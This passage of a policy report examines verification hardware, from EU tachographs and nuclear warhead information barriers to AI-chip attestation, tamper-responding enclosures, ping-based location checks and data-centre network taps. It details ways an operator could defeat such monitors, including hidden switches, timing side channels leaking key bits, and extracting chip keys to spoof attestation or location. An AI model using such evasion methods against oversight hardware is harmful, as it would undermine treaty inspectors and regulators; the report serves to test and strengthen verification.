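None of these numbers measures how well the certified equipment performed. Even at the end of 2010, only about 1.5 million of the six million vehicles had digital tachographs, and the European Commission had no historical data on fraud for comparison. Inspectors may also stop lorries that look suspicious, which pushes the rate up, while the statistics leave out any manipulation that inspectors miss. Police and hauliers widely believed that the digital device had reduced fraud, and it probably had, since the paper version was easy to tamper with, but the Commission conceded that quantitative evidence was limited.

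Certification did expose one weakness. In 2010, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that several security mechanisms required by law no longer met the requirements of ITSEC High. Codebreaking had advanced and the regulation had no procedure for updating them, so new tachographs risked being refused a certificate. The Commission treated this mainly as a future danger to stored and downloaded data.

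Inspectors were already finding other kinds of fraud. The two police and inspection associations attributed about 30% of tachograph offences to interference with the motion sensor or its signal, and about 40% of tachograph fraud to misuse of driver cards. For instance, a driver could get a second card by falsely reporting the first one lost, or borrow a colleague's. A cryptographic evaluation can confirm that a card is genuine, but not who is driving. Certification also did not ensure that the seals were adequate, because no European standard set a minimum performance for them. Some were easy to forge, and fakes were available online.

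The workshops that installed and sealed the equipment were another weak point. When authorities chose workshops for the digital system from those that had serviced the old one, they tried to exclude the estimated 30% that had been involved in fraud. Inspectors still doubted some of those that remained. A laboratory won't discover this problem if the maker sends it a correctly installed unit.

The later design changes dealt with the sensor more than the cryptography. A 2009 amendment required better resistance to magnetic fields and a second, independent source of data on the vehicle's motion, such as satellite positioning or another moving part. The European Commission expected this to make manipulation more complicated but not impossible. In 2011 it recommended recording the vehicle's location automatically by satellite, at an estimated cost of €5–10 per tachograph. It also recommended asking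 a European standards body to draw up standards for seals.

Another proposal was to read some data by radio from passing lorries, so that inspectors could let those that appeared to comply pass without stopping. This would save honest hauliers time. But if inspectors relied on the tachograph's own data to choose which lorries to stop, a haulier who had successfully falsified that data would also be less likely to be stopped.

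A better device can only do so much if inspections are rare. The Commission's assessment includes a formula for a haulier's expected gain from cheating, based on the work of the economist Gary Becker:

(1 − *p*) × *u* − *p* × *P* − *c*

Here *u* is the benefit, *p* the chance of detection, *P* the penalty and *c* the cost of cheating. This condition resembles the deterrence condition in the third section, except that a haulier who gets caught also loses the benefit. EU law required member states to check at least 3% of the days that drivers worked. If inspectors recognised manipulation on half of the falsified days they checked, *p* would be 1.5% for any one day. Ignoring the cost of cheating, the penalty would have to exceed about 66 times the day's gain to deter the haulier. Raising the recognition rate to 90% would lower this to about 36 times, which is still a heavy penalty for a small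 firm.

Some fraud has persisted. The trade publication trans.info reported that coordinated EU inspections of 368 vehicles found 376 infringements, including tachograph manipulation. That total also includes breaches of driving and rest times, so it doesn't show how common manipulation was. Trends in offences are also hard to interpret, because fewer checks would find fewer offences even if drivers behaved the same. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) records roadside checks on 3,564,138 vehicles, down 13% from 4,112,717 in 2019–2020. These figures don't show what share of manipulated lorries pass inspection. An authority could measure that by sending a few dozen deliberately manipulated lorries through its own checkpoints without warning the inspectors.

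## How can the operator and the inspectorate both trust the same device?

A state that lets a rival's monitor into a weapons plant or an AI data centre has good reason to fear that the device will pass secrets to the rival. The inspectorate worries that the operator has altered the monitor to give false readings. Both need to check the device, but whichever side has it last could have changed it after the other's check.

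Inspector authentication is the inspectorate's check that the device is genuine and reports truthfully. Host certification is the operator's check that the device is safe and does not spy. (Usage varies. PNNL noted that the IAEA applies "authentication" to data and calls the check on equipment a vulnerability assessment, while the UK government has used "equipment authentication" to mean approval by both sides.)

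### Why both sides want the last look

Satisfying one side is relatively straightforward, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos pointed out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, but satisfying both with the same device is harder. If the inspectorate opens the casing, X-rays the circuit boards and compares the software with a trusted copy, the operator can't be sure that the inspectors didn't add a hidden transmitter, so it wants to examine the device after them. But that gives the operator a chance to install something that falsifies the readings, so the inspectorate wants to look again. When the device is going to measure a nuclear weapon, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron expect both sides to insist on being the last to inspect it in private.

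More thorough examinations make this conflict worse. Someone who looks at a circuit board through a window in the casing has little opportunity to change it, but probably won't notice an altered chip. Taking the board apart might reveal the chip, but it also gives the examiner a chance to replace it.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, gave the operator, in this case the host country, a good deal of access to the inspectors' equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could partially disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The paper calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering". The inspectors'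 own checks were limited, largely because the treaty permitted only simple neutron counts.

Once a device has measured something secret, it may contain the secret, so the operator won't let the inspectors take it away and open it. Tolk (2007) of Sandia National Laboratories explained in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that devices can then no longer be sampled for laboratory examination. An AI company would probably raise the same objection to inspectors removing a monitor that had processed its internal traffic.

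Seeing the device work correctly is not enough for either side to trust it. Tolk warned that performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the device behave correctly during tests and give altered results in use. The operator, in turn, worries that a device will disclose nothing during certification but start leaking information later.

The operator therefore tests for radio signals, sound and stray signals on cables, and looks for side channels, unintended paths by which information leaves a system. Tolk's example is the time a radiation detector needs to reach a result, since a short time suggests a strong source. A deliberately altered device could leak much more. If it delayed each answer by one of 16 amounts, every answer would carry four hidden bits, and 64 answers could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Making every answer take the same time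 would close only that path.

MacArthur and his co-authors acknowledged that the operator seems to have the advantage, because it demands total confidence that no secret will leak, while the inspectorate accepts "appropriate" confidence in the reading. They thought two things would offset this. Either side can veto the design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so the operator will later be the inspector and has a reason not to abuse its position. The second depends on how reciprocal the arrangement is. If one country has far more data centres to inspect than the other, or makes all the monitors, that country's incentives are different.

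### Drawing units at random

Random selection lets the inspectorate examine a copy of the device instead of the device itself. The 2012 paper proposes six steps:

1. Both sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The operator certifies several finished units.
3. The inspectorate picks one at random for use and one or more others to take home. Any that remain go into storage under a joint seal, as spares.
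4. The inspectorate's own laboratory examines the units it took home. It can take as long as it likes and destroy them in the process, because they never return to service.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit together at the operator's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The operator was the last to privately examine the unit now in use, but did not know then which unit would be used. If the operator alters only a few units, the inspectorate may still take one of them away, and it is certain to do so if the operator alters them all.

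Suppose the operator has altered 2 of 20 units and the inspectorate examines 5. The chance that all 5 are untouched is

(15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 55%

so the examiners have a 45% chance of receiving at least one altered unit. If they examine 10, the chance rises to 76%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of altered units.

| Altered units among 20 | 5 examined | 10 examined | 15 examined |
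|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 72% | 96% | Over 99% |

How much protection this gives depends on how many of the unexamined units go into service. If the inspectorate uses only one of the 20, an operator who altered two has about a 7% chance that the unit in use is altered and none of the 5 examined units is. Altering three raises that chance to 8%, the highest the operator can reach, but also creates a 60% chance that an altered unit goes to the laboratory. If all 15 unexamined units go into service, an operator who altered two has a 55% chance that both are among them. An inspectorate that can afford plenty of spares is therefore much safer than one that has to use nearly everything it buys.

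AI data centres could need large numbers of monitors, which would make spot checks less likely to find an altered one. If an operator alters one of 1,000 taps and the inspectorate examines 50 at random, it has only a 5% chance of examining the altered one. The inspectorate could also assign taps to servers at random, so that the operator couldn't choose which server the altered tap monitors. However, an operator who can move work between servers could run the forbidden job wherever the altered tap ended up.

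The operator could use the same method against an inspectorate that may have supplied a few spying units. The operator will probably also want to check every unit, because a single leak could permanently expose a secret.

### Whether the examiners would recognise an alteration

These percentages hold only if the examiners recognise every altered unit they examine. If there is only a 50% chance that they can recognise the type of alteration the operator used, the 45% and 76% fall to about 22% and 38%. Examining 19 of the 20 units would still give only a 50% chance of detection, since a laboratory that can't recognise the change in one unit will miss it in all the others.

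Poor examiners also change the operator's best strategy. Suppose the inspectorate uses one unit, examines five, and has an 80% chance of recognising the alteration. An operator who alters three of the 20 units succeeds about 9% of the time. An operator who alters all 20 succeeds 20% of the time, because the outcome no longer depends on which units are drawn, only on whether the examiners recognise the alteration. Comparing the drawn units with one another would not reveal it, since they would all match.

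The examiners therefore need a trustworthy reference to compare the units with. Tolk recommended checking hardware against a "golden copy" bought through a trusted channel. He also recommended buying hardware and software, including compilers, anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which items to alter. Compilers turn readable source code into the code a device runs, and an altered one could insert a flaw that the source code doesn't show. Where practical, critical chips should come from a single production lot, which makes inspection simpler, presumably because innocent differences between batches can look like tampering.

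A laboratory could measure its examiners' skill by secretly giving them units that a third party had altered. But as with seals, showing that they recognize at least 95% of altered units would require testing them on 59 without a miss, and they might destroy every one. An inspectorate may never have a good estimate of this rate for a complex device, and it shouldn't overlook that because the figures from the random draw look precise.

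An earlier Los Alamos paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warned that people often treat random selection as a "panacea" when it exchanges one problem for another. The inspectorate gains time to examine a unit in its own laboratory, but it has to know that neither that unit nor the one in use has changed since the draw. The unit in use may be a large machine in the operator's building, many miles from the border. The inspectorate has to rely on seals and tamper-indicating enclosures to protect it, so random selection is only as reliable as those protections.

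That paper suggests building the device from small modules. Spare modules cost less than spare machines and are easier to carry home, though very small ones are easier to lose track of.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

The most serious attempts to satisfy both sides come from research on verifying that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but the exact measurements would reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a set of technology and procedures that hides the measurements and gives inspectors only an agreed answer, such as a green light if the amount of plutonium is above a threshold. This protects the operator's secrets, but it also hides most of the evidence inspectors would normally use to check the answer.

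NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, described 15 years of joint work with Britain that included three American systems:

- TRADS, from Sandia, estimates the isotopes in a plutonium object and a minimum mass, and reports only whether they match the declaration.
- TRIS, also from Sandia, compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored template from a reference object. The first version used a commercial signal analyser outside the protected casing. A 2010 version moved it inside.
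- CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, also matches templates. It used a simple processor and open code, so that both sides could examine it easily, and locked each template with two keys so that neither side could read or change it alone.

British and American specialists tried out these systems and others on classified British objects in 2003. In 2005 they measured American objects, some of them classified, without knowing what was in the containers. Each technique could confirm some of the declared properties, but none could confirm all. These trials tested accuracy and did not show whether an operator could have altered the equipment unnoticed.

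In 2011 the two countries played fictitious states in an exercise to verify the dismantlement of a realistic mock-up that contained real nuclear material. The exercise included procedures for authenticating the equipment, and NNSA reported that it highlighted an inherent conflict between the operator's certification and the inspectors' authentication. Specialists had met in 2009 to discuss authentication technologies, several of which turned out to be less applicable than they had expected. By 2014 they favoured developing equipment jointly. They were working on a portal monitor, a radiation detector that checks what passes through a doorway, which was meant to satisfy both sides.

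Britain and the United States are unusually easy partners for this because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. A failed information barrier would have leaked only what they were already allowed to share, so they could use real warheads and components. But the agreement also means that neither had much reason to attack the other's equipment as a hostile state would.

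### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain's work with Norway, which began in 2007, required stricter secrecy. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire them. The two countries therefore designed an information barrier together without using any secret weapons data.

According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each country built a prototype from the joint design. A germanium detector measured the gamma radiation from a container, and an electronic unit showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red light otherwise. The unit, which used standard commercial parts and ran on batteries, then deleted its data. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the operator to swap out any module and then check the removed one for alterations. After a measurement, they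 could still access every module except the one that processed the data, which would have held the secrets. That exception is awkward for the inspectorate because the data-processing module is also the best place to hide an alteration that produces a false green light.

The prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state, Britain played the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times and confirmed the declared material each time. Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures.

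But the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. The operator supplied everything that the inspectors used in the sensitive area, and nobody checked whether it had been altered. The operator's side also had lapses. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave some of them a chance to take unsupervised measurements. The exercise showed that the procedure was workable between cooperative teams, but it provided no evidence about how well the barrier would withstand a team trying to defeat it.

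Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reported later tests on real plutonium. In 2012, the team measured samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on recognised plutonium standards, partly to estimate the rate of false results in a laboratory. The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out whether either version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but it needs a compiler, which the inspectorate would also have to trust. Assembly code is much closer to what the processor runs and needs only a simpler translation program.

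The partners published the algorithm, and Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) analysed its robustness and sensitivity in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*. This was a useful second look but not an independent attack, because it came from Norwegian institutions, including two that had taken part in the Initiative.

Three problems remained after all this work:

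- Inspectors could confirm that an object had certain properties of a warhead, but not that it was the declared warhead. Researchers call this the initialization problem. A template has the same difficulty, because someone has to obtain it from an object known to be genuine.
- In a 2010 exercise, the operator withheld details of the building and the container for security reasons. The inspectors could not tell whether the operator could fool the detector from outside, and never settled on a suitable inspection strategy.
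- Authenticating the equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping track of it, was elaborate and slow. The 2015 paper calls the barrier a "research tool" and says that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection.

Joint design removes one source of suspicion, since neither side has to accept a component it doesn't understand. But it depends on both governments wanting the agreement to work, which MacArthur and his co-authors assumed.

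### China's questions to Nvidia

The same dispute has already arisen over AI chips, without a treaty or a joint design. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold to Chinese customers. It asked for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The US government had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier.

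The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The quoted statement did not name the experts or cite a test that had found such a function in an H20.

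Nvidia denied the allegation. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CTV News, that the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that a hidden control would help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He also wrote that product security requires "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with international standards. But the post did not name a laboratory that had validated the H20 or give any results.

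Nvidia may well have been telling the truth, but China could not rely on its denial, because the company wanted to sell the chips and is subject to American law. China could not easily settle the question by itself either. The chips are on sale, so Chinese laboratories could cut up as many as they liked, but they would find it much harder to recognise a hidden function. An advanced AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, the full design belongs to the maker, and there is no agreed reference copy. Comparing chips with each other would not reveal a hidden function that they all shared. Reciprocity would not help much, because the United States does not depend on Chinese AI chips in the same way.

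Even if both governments had agreed to put a monitoring feature on a chip, so that it was not a secret backdoor, the operator would still have to check whether it did anything else, such as revealing the chip's location or accepting a command to shut down. The inspectorate would have to check whether the operator had changed it. Both would be examining a product whose maker has commercial reasons to keep most of the design secret.

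Even the agreed output could reveal too much. The essay in War on the Rocks says that a series of summary reports about chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and power data. It proposes that the inspected party should be able to verify what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed, but says that whether this can be done against a state is conjecture. A host certification would therefore have to cover months of expected reports together, including what better analysis might later extract from them.

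The warhead work favours a small separate device with few functions, standard parts and a design that both sides know completely. An AI chip has none of these qualities, so an inspectorate should probably put as little of the monitoring as possible on the chip. Some network-tap designs go further and do not need a processor that both sides trust.

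## Do AI chips and their enclosures hold up when the operator has physical control?

Network taps and power meters sit outside the AI chip, so two rivals can inspect them more easily, but they record only what goes in and out. Features built into the chip could record the work itself. Baker and colleagues compared six ways of verifying an AI agreement and judged that on-chip features would give the fullest view of how chips are used and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

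An on-chip monitoring system would have to identify the chip, show what software it is running, and report its location or how much computing it has done. It would also have to stop the operator from altering those reports, even though the operator can take the chip out of its rack and work on it with instruments.

Some of the security features that monitoring hardware could use already exist. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that its maker has approved. Confidential computing keeps a customer's data in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Companies mostly adopt these features for cybersecurity, whereas an inspectorate would use them against the machine's owner.

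### From the key in the chip to the inspectorate's check

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its software. Later, the inspectorate's computer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The inspectorate checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old reply.

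Each step depends on an assumption that somebody has to test:

| Step | What the inspectorate assumes | What a laboratory would test |
|---|---|---|
| The maker issues the key | Nobody kept a copy or certified a counterfeit chip | Whether an audit of the factory's records finds duplicates planted by the testers |
| The chip stores the key | The operator can't extract the key or misuse it | Effort needed with unlimited access to the chip, its memory and its power supply |
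| The chip hashes its software | The hash describes what really runs, including after start-up | Whether testers can run altered software without changing the hash |
| The chip replies | The reply comes from this chip and is current | How the inspectorate's computer handles old, redirected and missing replies |
| The inspectorate checks the list | The approved software has no serious flaws | Attacks on every approved version |

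The result is worthless if any of the five assumptions is false. If each independently had a 95% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 77% of the time.

Large projects are harder to hide from the inspectorate because the operator would have to falsify the reports of every chip involved. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. If extracting a key took two days of skilled work, doing so for 10,000 chips would take 20,000 working days, or about 90 people working for a year, and all of them would have to keep quiet. But a flaw in the approved software might let the operator compromise every chip at once, just as one stolen key can compromise all the smartcards that share it.

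### What the makers promise about physical attacks

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine the attestation of widely used secure enclaves. Intel and AMD, which make processors with such enclaves, do not intend the enclaves to resist this type of physical attack.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible for the product the chipmakers sell. A bank that rents computing from a large cloud company worries mainly about software attacks, and it can rely on the company's guards and locked doors to keep strangers away from the hardware. When an inspectorate relies on the same enclave, the guards work for the operator, who is the potential attacker. The makers' promise depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware, and that condition no longer holds. An evaluation that leaves out physical attacks therefore can't show whether the operator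 could defeat the monitoring hardware, however thoroughly it covers software.

The inspectorate could try to prevent the operator from physically accessing the servers by locking them in a cage with its own seals and cameras. The attestation would then be about as trustworthy as the seals and cameras, at least against an attacker who needs to touch the hardware.

In 2026, attestation became part of a commercial tool for export compliance, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the tool's open-source program on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program collects data about the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool has been generally available since May. It works with three generations of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, but supports attestation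 only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, the inspectorate would rely on unattested data from a server that the operator controls.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its location verification tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside Nvidia has checked that figure. The number of chips covered is also little evidence of how well the tool would work against an operator trying to defeat it. The tool looks well suited to honest customers who need to prove to US officials that they still have their chips. A dishonest customer would control the server, the installed program and the network connection, leaving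 attestation as the main obstacle.

### Why confidence in the chips is hard to reach

Baker and colleagues describe the security challenges of on-chip verification as "severe" and give untrusted suppliers as an example. The chip's maker issues the key and also designs the hardware that protects it, so an inspectorate in a rival country would have to trust the maker on both counts.

They list four pieces of work that remain to be done on the chips:

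- Someone has to find a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design. China would have needed something like this to settle its question about Nvidia's H20.
- Engineers need to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection on the chip.
- Makers of leading AI chips have to adopt those designs.
- Even if the basic software on a chip is trustworthy, the inspectorate needs a method for working out what job the chip is doing, since the operator may have disguised the code.

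The third item would probably take the longest, because a chip maker gains little from publishing part of its design and redesigning a product around it. None of the four would help much with chips already in service. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced, whereas some network taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips.

They also list outside testing as work still to be done, and suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a NIST contest attack the designs once these are developed. Until then, confidence in a chip's security features rests largely on its maker's own work, and the history of seals and payment terminals is a reason not to rely heavily on that.

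Baker and colleagues are still optimistic in the long run because they could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. Those answers have some value, but they are based on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis, in a working paper that had not yet had formal peer review. A vulnerability assessment would start from these answers and test them.

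### Putting the chip in a tamper-responding enclosure

A casing might protect a chip that can't protect itself from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure that detects intrusion. The device is called a flexHEG, short for the paper's title. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work.

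The enclosure also contains a guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor between the AI chip and everything outside. It can access the data and instructions that pass in and out, and some of the chip's internal activity. It can sign and encrypt its reports. Many such devices could combine their reports into one statement, for example that training a certain model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without disclosing the exact amount. The guarantee processor could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden jobs from running on the chip.

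If the detection layer senses an attempt to break in, it triggers the erasure of all secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the reports. It could optionally also blow many microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

When an ordinary monitor erases its keys, the equipment it was monitoring keeps working. If the fuses destroy the AI chip along with the keys, the operator loses an expensive chip and can't use it for anything secret. But an honest operator whose enclosure triggers by accident also loses the chip.

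#### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A leading AI chip produces roughly a kilowatt of heat, far more than older tamper-responding devices such as the IBM 4758. That heat has to leave through metal or liquid that crosses the enclosure's boundary, and the tamper-detection layer must cover this path without blocking the heat. The layer must also withstand, for years, the large temperature changes that occur whenever a job starts or stops. Testers should therefore attack some enclosures that have already been through months of heating and cooling, since a sensor that has drifted may be easier to get past.

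Laboratories could do most of this testing without destroying any AI chips. A heater of the same size and power can stand in for the chip, which makes it affordable to attack dozens of enclosures. They need real chips only to check that the erasure and the fuses work.

Repairs are awkward because the sensors can't distinguish a technician opening the casing from an attacker. Petrie and colleagues allow for several AI chips in one enclosure, which would save on casings and guarantee processors, but each enclosure would need to be opened more often. If each chip has a 5% chance per year of a fault that requires opening the enclosure, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34% chance of needing to be opened each year. Each time, the parties must either discard the contents or send the unit to a workshop they both trust, and European tachographs show that relying on workshops can go wrong.

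The false-alarm rate determines how much the inspectorate can learn from an alarm. If 1% of enclosures go off by accident each year, an operator with 10,000 of them should expect about 100 accidental alarms a year, give or take ten or so. Five extra alarms from failed attacks would not stand out. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be about one accidental alarm a year, and five more would be hard to attribute to accident. The higher rate would also cost an honest operator $3 million a year if each accidental alarm meant losing a $30,000 chip.

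A laboratory can hardly demonstrate a false-alarm rate that low. By the same reasoning as for seals, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% a year takes about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 300 units running for a year. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 enclosure-years. That much evidence can only come from using the enclosures in large numbers, perhaps first in data centres whose owners want them for their own security.

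#### Who could switch the chips off?

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This should reassure an operator who fears a hidden "kill switch", which was part of China's complaint about Nvidia. But they also suggest that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless its firmware is updated regularly, such as every three months. Whoever issues the updates could then stop the chips by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues envisage that a group of states might have to approve changes to the rules jointly. The same arrangement could apply to updates, but the chips would also stop if the group couldn't agree to issue one.

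Updates also complicate testing. With four updates a year, a laboratory that spends six months attacking one version will finish after a newer one has replaced it. The laboratory would have to test the update mechanism especially thoroughly, then examine each change before release.

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand highly motivated states. They are confident that some version of the proposal is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. They were describing a design, and Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the things someone still had to design and manufacture. Published results from an independent attack on even a crude prototype with a heater inside would be more informative than further argument about whether such an enclosure is possible.

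### Checking where a chip is

Location is one of the simpler things a chip could report, and the United States could use it to enforce the restrictions it has placed since 2022 on exports of advanced AI chips to China. One estimate puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise about a report he wrote with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has denied that there was any evidence of chips being diverted, as reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory.

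The CSET team assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a type of geolocation, met all four criteria. All the others failed on security, including satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

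#### What a ping can prove

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a reply that arrives after one millisecond must have come from within 150 kilometres. Signals in ordinary optical fibre are about a third slower, so the chip is probably within 100 kilometres, but a cautious inspectorate should use 150 in case the operator has a faster link.

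An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it travel faster than light, so it is easy to make the chip seem farther away than it is and hard to make it seem closer. Regulators can use this by placing servers near the permitted sites and requiring quick replies.

Any delay unrelated to distance makes the location estimate less precise. A reply can prove that a chip is within 20 miles only if it arrives within about 0.2 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to compute it. A laboratory should measure how long genuine chips take and how much this varies, because each spare millisecond in the time limit adds 150 kilometres to the radius.

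CSET expects a ping to locate a chip to within 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from another outlet's account. A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles. This may be accurate enough for export control, where the question is usually which country the chip is in. A treaty inspectorate may need to know which building it is in, and a ping could not reliably distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one nearby.

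#### Cost and evasion

CSET compared the costs of pings and physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result is strong within the model, but running more scenarios can't correct a wrong assumption about how smugglers would respond. Feldgoise himself said that ping-based checks have serious limitations and saw physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

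His goal was also modest. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, which would deter some smuggling, though he thought it impossible to know how much. In the deterrence condition from the third section, this raises the cost of the attack, *K*. But an inspectorate needs much stronger evidence before it can treat a ping as proof that a rival is keeping a treaty.

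Unresponsive chips are a good source of leads, but many of those leads will be false. If 1% of 100,000 chips are switched off or broken on a given day, 1,000 will fail to respond, and 100 stolen chips will be hard to distinguish from them. After a few months, most of the chips that weren't stolen should be back in service or have repair records, and inspectors could visit the sites of the rest.

A chip that answers the ping may be a bigger problem, because the ping shows the location of whatever holds the key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, which would compromise the check. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. The ping therefore has the same weakness as attestation, and a laboratory that has measured how hard it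 is to extract a chip's key has also done much of the testing for the location check.

#### Fingerprints and quantum checks

Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. These results are promising, but they are weak evidence about large fleets. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that two different GPUs look alike. A test on 20 GPUs involves 190 pairs, so it has a 98% chance of finding no lookalikes. In a fleet of 100,000, each GPU would have about ten lookalikes, and an operator who owns the fleet could search for them. Testers would also need to check whether a fingerprint survives ageing and changes in temperature, and whether an operator could imitate one.

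Physicists at NIST and elsewhere have demonstrated a location check that does not require trust in the equipment at the other end. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes the experiment, in which two stations 195 metres apart used entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties, to confirm the position of a third party between them. A cheater who tries to copy the quantum information disturbs it, and the stations can detect the disturbance. One of the physicists thought practical use was more than a decade away. The check would establish only the position of the quantum equipment, so someone would still have to make sure that the AI chip was attached to it.

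#### Location without use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides export verification into checks on where the chips are, who has them or can access them, and what those people do with them. A ping checks only location. It can't show who is renting a chip over the internet, so the US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access.

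The third question matters most for a treaty that limits training but allows inference, because a chip in its declared building responds to a ping equally fast whether it has been running inference or training a forbidden model.

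## How can network taps and power meters in an AI data centre be tested?

To tell inference from forbidden training, an inspectorate needs evidence of what the chips are computing. Some researchers would rather record what goes in and out of the chips than trust the chips themselves.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that people can inspect a simple link far more easily than a processor. Naci Cankaya wrote the draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding a component or changing its layout. Such sabotage is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. The simplest optical splitter, the part that copies traffic from a fibre, is made of strands of glass fused together, and either side can check it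 under a microscope. The proposed system is meant to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

A tap's location determines what it can record. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes taps on links to the outside world from taps on links within the data centre. The outer links carry customers' requests and the model's replies, while the inner links carry the numbers that chips exchange when working on a model together. Those numbers travel at much higher speeds and mean little by themselves. Tapping only the outer links is cheaper but misses any work whose results stay inside the data centre.

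### One request, from the tap to the rerun

The first section outlined the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. In more detail, this is what happens when a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre:

1. The question goes in and the reply comes out over a tapped link, mixed with all the other traffic.
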